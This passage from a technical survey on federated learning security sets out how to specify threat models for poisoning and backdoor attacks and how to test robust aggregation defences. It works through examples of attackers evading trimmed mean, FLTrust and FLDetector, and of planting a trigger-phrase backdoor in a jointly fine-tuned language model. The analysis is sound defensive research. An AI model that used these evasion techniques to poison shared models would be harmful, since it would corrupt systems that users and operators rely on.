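The two are treated differently because knowledge is easy to copy and impossible to take back. Once someone publishes a server's rule, every attacker can use it. By contrast, an attacker needs money or effort for each additional phone, and the provider can increase the amount needed with device checks and registration. The provider can also detect and remove malicious clients.

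A reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar distinction. They accepted defences against attackers that can only query a system, but called it unreasonable to rely on a defence that works only because the attacker doesn't know what it is. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that such work can still be useful if poorly informed attackers are the likely threat. This is a reasonable argument for research, because a defence that stops most real attackers has some value. It is weaker for an operator choosing a defence for several years, because the defence's rule may become public in that time.

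An attacker's knowledge can depend on its capabilities. An attacker usually has to break into the server to read honest clients' updates, so the provider can limit that knowledge by protecting the server. If a defence has a proven guarantee that holds even against an attacker who can read those updates, the designer doesn't need to decide whether to rely on the server's security.

A designer can also trust some limits on an attacker's capability more than others. If the server clips every update to length $M$, even a malicious client cannot exceed that length. The claim that attackers control at most 0.01% of phones is a forecast, and it may stop being true if the provider relaxes its device checks. Relaxing them because few fake clients have registered would repeat the mistake of switching from A to B, since the strict checks may be the reason there were so few.

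The approach fails when one person controls many clients that look independent. Suppose 20 hospitals train a model together, and the server uses a trimmed mean that removes three values at each end. If each hospital has a 1% chance of becoming malicious, independently of the others, the chance of four or more malicious hospitals is about 0.004%. Now suppose four of the hospitals pay the same contractor to maintain their software, and there is a 1% chance that one of the contractor's employees tampers with the software at all four. The chance of four or more malicious hospitals is at least 1%, more than 200 times as high.

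Here, professional maintenance gives one insider access to four clients, a risk that checking each hospital separately would not reveal. Shejwalkar and colleagues, however, count such maintenance among the reasons to expect little model poisoning in such groups.

The operator could instead set the server to trim four values at each end, because four is the largest number of clients that any one person can reach. This raises the trimmed mean's proven coefficient $\kappa$ from 1.6 to 2.7, which weakens the guarantee in every round, and the server discards more data from hospitals with unusual patients. The operator must also find out who maintains each hospital's software, which the hospitals may not want to disclose.

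Even then, the attacker may control more clients than estimated. If the server trims three values at each end, a fourth malicious client can move the result any distance. If the server first clips every update to length $M$, the one malicious value that survives trimming can add at most $M/14$ to the average of the 14 values that remain. Clipping loses some accuracy if $M$ is low enough to shorten honest updates.

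## What a realistic threat model should state

Several studies call their attackers practical but make very different assumptions about them. Bi and colleagues let an attacker poison the data of up to 5% of clients or write the updates of up to 1%. These limits are 50 and 100 times those that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for the same two attackers. Readers can compare such results only if each study states what its attacker wants, knows and can do, and how the server can respond.

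NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current edition of its taxonomy, defines terms for part of this list. An attacker may want to make a system unusable, cause chosen errors or extract private information. Its capabilities may include controlling the training data, model, test data or source code, querying the model, and choosing the labels of training examples. Its knowledge ranges from black-box (little or none) to white-box (everything).

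These categories cover machine learning in general, so they fit federated learning imperfectly. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use only the interfaces open to ordinary users, but an ordinary client in federated learning receives the whole global model. The six capabilities also leave out how many clients the attacker controls, how often those clients take part and whether they cooperate.

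NIST lists source code control among attacker capabilities, but papers on federated learning seldom consider it. An attacker who tampers with a software library could change its random number generator. If a server uses that generator to choose its aggregation rule, the attacker would be able to predict the choice.

### The goal and the harm that counts as failure

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify an attacker's goal by three distinctions: whether the attacker wants errors on ordinary inputs or on inputs it has altered, whether it wants them on a few chosen inputs or on nearly all, and whether it wants a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. A company that wants a keyboard to suggest its brand after a common phrase needs one particular answer to a few unaltered inputs. The defender has to test that phrase, because the attack will hardly change average accuracy.

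Researchers should decide how much harm counts as a failure of the defence before they run the tests. Krauß and Dmitrienko counted a backdoor that worked 60% of the time as a failed attack, but an advertiser would be very satisfied with that success rate.

The threat model should also specify whose accuracy matters. An average accuracy drop of 2 points could mean that every client loses 2 points, or that one client in 25 loses 50. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that only 4% measured performance client by client.

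### Knowledge, item by item

The label "white-box" is too broad, so a threat model should list each fact the attacker might know and state whether they know it. The defaults below are based on how an attacker could learn each fact.

| Item | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | known | most rules come from published papers, and there are few to guess from |
| Thresholds and other settings | known | the attacker can often estimate them from its own clients |
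| Global model | known whenever the server selects a malicious client | the server sends it |
| Malicious clients' data and updates | known and shared | one person may control all these clients |
| Honest clients' updates | unknown | clients send them only to the server, over encrypted channels |
| Server's reference data | attacker has similar data | the data must resemble the clients' own to be useful |
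| Server's random draws | odds known, result unknown | the server can draw after the updates arrive |

Chen and colleagues likewise assume that malicious clients know only their own information and what other malicious clients have recorded. A deployment may depart from these defaults, as when a project publishes every participant's update. A study should also run one test in which the attacker sees the honest updates, to find out how much the defence relies on the server's security.

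### How many clients, and how often they take part

A threat model should state how the attacker gained control of the malicious clients as well as how many there are, because the attacker's access depends on the method. Hacked phones hold real data, fake accounts have none, and a hospital employee may have access to the data but not to the training software. Any percentage of malicious clients should also come with a count, because 1% may mean one client or ten million.

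The attacker's share of the population can differ from its share of a training round. Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, point out that a server can reach phones only when they are available, and that availability varies with the time of day. Suppose an ordinary phone is idle, charging and on wi-fi for three hours a day, while an attacker keeps its phones in that state all day. An attacker with 0.01% of the phones then has about 0.08% of those available at an average moment. If the server selects 5,000 clients, the chance that a round includes a malicious one rises from 39% to

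$$1 - (1-0.0008)^{5000} \approx 98\%.$$

The provider can prevent this by limiting how often it selects the same phone, but it then needs some way to recognise the phone.

Malicious clients need not attack in every round they join. *FLAegis* criticises an earlier defence, which filters out clients based on their past attacks, for assuming that the same attackers are active in every round. An attacker could have half its clients behave honestly for a month while the others attack, then switch their roles. The threat model should allow this unless something prevents it. It should also assume that malicious clients cooperate fully, since a person who controls ten phones can copy anything from one to another.

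The threat model should also state whether the attacker can write model updates or only alter training data. If the attacker can only alter data, the model should state whether that includes the labels, a question NIST raises. In a keyboard model, the label is the next word, so anyone who types false text controls it. In a hospital, an attacker may be able to alter scans but not the diagnoses, which a separate laboratory supplies.

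### Duration

NIST describes three real poisoning incidents, none of them in federated learning. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Attackers also submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to make it misclassify that family. In each case, the attackers relied on the developers' continued updates to the model after its release.

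An experiment with a fixed number of rounds may therefore miss the period when an attack is most likely. The number of rounds also affects how much damage an attack does. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023) examined a defence called FedRecover in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*. FedRecover's designers had trained a digit classifier for 2,000 rounds, with one gradient step per client per round, and an attack on trimmed mean reduced the classifier's accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used federated averaging, which takes many steps per round, and needed only 50 rounds. The same attack then reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 96.7%.

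Faster training leaves attackers less time if training stops after 50 rounds, but a keyboard model that learns new words every week keeps training indefinitely. The threat model should specify when the attacker arrives, how many rounds it has, and how long the harm must last after it leaves. NIST notes that most backdoors fade unless the malicious clients keep taking part.

### What the server can see

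An operator cannot use Krum and secure aggregation together in their standard forms, but lists of software features can obscure this. Two of the three platforms that Chen and colleagues found to offer Krum, IBM Federated Learning and Flower, also offer secure aggregation. Huawei's MindSpore Federated also lists a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. A server could run Krum there without exposing individual updates to its operator, but the threat model would then have to cover attacks on the processor.

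Norm bounding can work with secure aggregation if each client proves that its update's norm is within the bound. RoFL (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023) does this with cryptographic commitments, which hide a number but prevent the sender from changing it afterwards.

In outline, client $i$ rounds one parameter of its update to an integer $u_i$ and adds a secret mask $r_i$. The clients have arranged their masks so that they sum to zero. Each client sends the server

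$$C_i = g^{u_i} h^{r_i},$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can work out how to write $h$ as a power of $g$. The server multiplies the commitments together, and the masks cancel:

$$\prod_i C_i = g^{\sum_i u_i} h^{\sum_i r_i} = g^{\sum_i u_i}.$$

The sum is a fairly small integer, so the server can find it by search. It learns nothing else about the individual values.

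Each client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server check a statement about the hidden number without learning the number. To prove that a value is between 0 and 31, a client can commit to five binary digits, prove that each is 0 or 1, and prove that together they encode the committed value. To prove that the update's norm is at most $M$, it proves that the squares of the update's parameters sum to at most $M^2$.

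In the earlier example of five clients, with values in tenths, the honest clients commit to 8, 10, 11 and 13. With a limit of 20, the attacker cannot produce a valid proof for 1,000, so it commits to 20. The server finds a sum of 62 and an average of 1.24, the same as if it had clipped the update itself. An attacker that uses the wrong mask leaves a stray power of $h$ in the product, which makes the sum unreadable and spoils the round but can't shift the model.

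These proofs take a lot of computation because a model may have millions of parameters. If the limit applies to each parameter separately, the server can request proofs for a random tenth of them, chosen after the clients have committed. A client that exceeds the limit in 50 parameters then escapes detection with probability $0.9^{50}$, about 0.5%, but one that exceeds it in only five escapes 59% of the time.

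RoFL removes the need for the server to see individual updates, but it does not strengthen norm bounding. A malicious client can still send the most harmful update that the norm bound allows.

### Clean data on the server

Some defences require the server to hold data it trusts. FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains on such data in every round to produce the server's own update, $\Delta_0$. It gives client $i$ a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative:

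$$T_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\bigr).$$

It then rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them by score:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i} \sum_i T_i \, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\, \Delta_i .$$

Enormous updates gain nothing, and an update that points away from the server's has no influence at all.

If the reference data are biased, the same formula penalises honest clients. Suppose a keyboard provider collects its clean text from office workers. Teenagers' updates may then point only slightly in the server's direction and get low scores, or point away from it and be ignored. A check on the same clean text would not reveal the problem. *FLAegis* warns that another defence that uses trusted data may also be unsuitable for clients whose data differ greatly.

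A leak does a different kind of harm. An attacker with a copy of the reference data can train on it and calculate $\Delta_0$ almost exactly. Suppose eight honest clients have varied data and each scores 0.2. Two malicious clients mix $\Delta_0$ with a harmful direction so that they each score 0.7. Their share of the total weight is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.7}{8 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 0.7} \approx 47\%,$$

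although they make up only 20% of the clients. Secrecy adds less protection against an attacker that has realistic data of its own, and PoisonedFL defeated FLTrust on CIFAR-10 without any data.

Attackers might also alter the reference data, for instance if the server collects them from public websites. The server's update would then point the wrong way, and FLTrust would favour clients whose updates pointed the same way. A threat model should specify who supplied the data, which clients they represent, and whether an attacker could read or change them. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan et al.) studies only defences that do not use such data, because a real server may not have any.

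### Attested devices

Device attestation lets a server check what software a phone is running. The phone's hardware holds a private key that the manufacturer has certified. The server sends a fresh random number, and the phone signs it together with a report on its operating system and app. The server verifies the signature and the manufacturer's certificate. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.

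This makes fake clients much more expensive, because one computer can no longer imitate a thousand phones. It also makes writing updates directly harder, since that usually requires modified software. It does not stop false data, because a person can still type nonsense into a genuine app on a genuine phone.

Attestation can replace the proofs in RoFL if the server trusts the app to clip its own updates. But an attacker who bypasses attestation can also remove the clipping, whereas a cryptographic proof works even if the attacker has rewritten all the software on the phone.

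Attackers may extract an attestation key from one phone and use it to pass off many fake phones as genuine until the manufacturer revokes it. A provider may also admit older phones that don't support attestation, in which case an attacker will imitate those. The threat model should therefore state whether the provider uses attestation and what happens to devices that fail it.

### Three deployments

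The next table gives the entries for a phone keyboard with a billion users, a group of 20 hospitals, and 200 loosely vetted volunteers who fine-tune a language model together. The figures are starting points that an operator would replace with its own. In all three cases, the attacker knows the aggregation rule and its settings, and the clients it controls cooperate fully.

| Entry | Phone keyboard | Hospitals | Language model volunteers |
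|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | promote chosen words, or slightly lower accuracy | misdiagnose one group of patients | produce a chosen response to a trigger phrase |
| Honest updates | unknown | unknown unless the attacker breaks into the server | known if the project publishes them |
| Malicious clients | 0.01% of phones, through hacking | every hospital that one contractor can reach, say four | as many accounts as one person can register |
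| Access | updates on hacked phones, data on others | data for clinical staff, updates for IT staff | updates |
| Participation | occasional, more often if the phones are always available | every round | every round |
| Duration | indefinite | months, with later retraining | weeks, but copies of the model remain in use |
| Server sees | the sum | individual updates, if the hospitals agree | individual updates |
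| Clean data | public or purchased text | a shared set of scans | plenty of ordinary text, no examples of the trigger |
| Checks on clients | attestation | contracts and known staff | an email address |
| Failure | the chosen word appears in 5% of relevant suggestions | any patient group loses 2 points | the trigger works 1% of the time |

Phone keyboards were among the first large applications of federated learning. Wang and colleagues list next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and new-word discovery among Google's uses, and Apple used it for its QuickType keyboard. A phone may take part in training only once, which leaves the provider no earlier updates from that phone for comparison. Khan and colleagues therefore consider both FedRecover and the detection method FLDetector incompatible with cross-device training.

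Norm bounding remains possible, and the provider can use the threat model to estimate how far an attacker could still move the model. Suppose each update is limited to norm $M$, and each round has 5,000 clients, of which 0.01% are malicious. That is 0.5 malicious clients per round on average, enough to shift the mean update by $M/10{,}000$. If the attacker pushes in the same direction for 1,000 rounds and honest training doesn't counteract it, the total shift is $0.1M$, or $0.8M$ if the attacker's phones are always available. The provider can then test whether a shift of that size is enough to introduce a backdoor.

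A single hospital in a group of 20 can move the average by $M/20$ in every round, which is 500 times as far as the keyboard attacker moves it in an average round. Four hospitals can move it by $M/5$. Norm bounding alone is therefore a weak defence here. The hospitals can do better if they let the server inspect individual updates, but those updates may leak information about patients. Either way, each hospital can test every new model on its own patients before using it. Such tests would reveal harm to a particular group if some hospital treats enough of its members, but they would not reveal a hidden trigger.

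The volunteers' project is the hardest to defend, because nothing in the table limits the number of malicious clients. Fake participants don't need expensive processors, since they can make up updates instead of computing them. Once they outnumber the honest volunteers, the guarantees for robust rules no longer apply. The organisers need a check, such as invitations or a deposit, that lets them put a figure on how many accounts one person can obtain. If the figure is 20 accounts out of 200, they can choose a rule that tolerates 10% malicious clients.

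Norm limits also need care in this setting. Participants often train only an adapter: they leave a large matrix of weights fixed and add to it the product $BA$ of two much smaller matrices. If a client changes these by $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$, the model's weights change by

$$(B+\Delta B)(A+\Delta A) - BA = B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,A + \Delta B\,\Delta A .$$

Suppose the server limits $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ to length $M$ each. The change in the weights, before averaging, can then be as long as $M(\lVert A \rVert + \lVert B \rVert) + M^2$. With $M = 0.5$, the maximum is 1.25 when $A$ and $B$ have length 1, and 4.25 when they have grown to length 4. The same threshold then lets an attacker make a change more than three times as large later in training, so a threat model should state which quantity the server limits.

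### Testing against the threat model

In their 2023 review of 50 defence papers, Khan and colleagues found that almost 40% tested only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels. About half gave all clients data from the same distribution, and 30% drew most of their conclusions from the handwritten digits of MNIST. The choice of task can decide the result. In their own tests of trimmed mean, a fifth of the clients were malicious, and the attacker knew the rule but not the honest clients' data:

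| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| FEMNIST | 82% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 50% |

How researchers divide a dataset among simulated clients also matters. The scheme by Fang and colleagues groups clients by the classes they favour, so clients within a group have similar data. Researchers can instead draw a separate mix of classes for each client from a Dirichlet distribution. *Decoding FL Defenses* compares the two methods on images of clothing, with trimmed mean as the defence. At the most uneven settings, accuracy without an attack was 84% with groups and 86% with separate mixes. The attack by Fang and colleagues reduced it to 75% with groups and 59% with separate mixes. Separate mixes are a harder test of a defence because they make the honest updates vary more.

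The main test should use an attacker that knows the rule and its thresholds and designs its updates accordingly. Khan and colleagues did this for FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its previous one and from the latest change in the global model:

$$\hat\Delta_t = \Delta_{t-1} + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $H$ is an estimate of how the client's gradient changes as the model moves. Clients that repeatedly differ from their predictions look suspicious. The attacker makes the same prediction for its own clients and adds a harmful change about as large as an ordinary prediction error. In all but one of the combinations of dataset, training method and malicious share that Khan and colleagues tried, FLDetector missed some malicious clients. It also removed honest ones in many cases. For defences with several checks, AutoAdapt can search for the strongest update that passes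 them all.

A second test should use an attacker that doesn't know the defence, with everything else unchanged. If this attacker lowers the model's accuracy by 5 points and the informed attacker lowers it by 30, then 25 points of the protection depend on keeping the defence secret, and an operator can decide whether that is acceptable. Each attack should also be run against a server with no defence, because an attack that fails there can't be used to test the defence.

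Both tests should cover a range of proportions of malicious clients, from zero to well beyond the limit in the threat model. Testing at zero shows how much the defence reduces performance when nobody attacks, and testing beyond the limit shows how far the threat model can underestimate the proportion before the defence fails. A keyboard defence designed for 0.01% that fails at 1% has a wide margin, while a hospital defence designed for four malicious members that fails at five has very little margin.

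The attack has to suit the server's aggregation rule at every malicious share in this range. Khan and colleagues varied the share in a language task built from posts by 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow. They found that an attack by 20% of clients did considerable damage under plain averaging, but attacks by fewer than 2% did none. However, they used the attack by Fang and colleagues, which limits its updates to get past robust aggregation rules, so their results understate the danger to plain averaging.

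Results should cover the whole training run, not only its last round. Chen and colleagues, who average over the final tenth of the rounds, regard an unstable backdoor as a smaller practical threat. Whether it is smaller depends on how the provider releases its models. If a backdoor works perfectly in one round out of ten and not at all in the others, its average success rate is 10%, but a provider that releases a new model every week will send a working backdoor to its users about five times a year. Papers should therefore also report the share of rounds in which the harm exceeds the level that counts as failure.

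Published attack code also needs checking. The benchmark *BackFed* grew out of a code review that found errors in the official code for several backdoor attacks. These errors made the attacks look more effective than they were.
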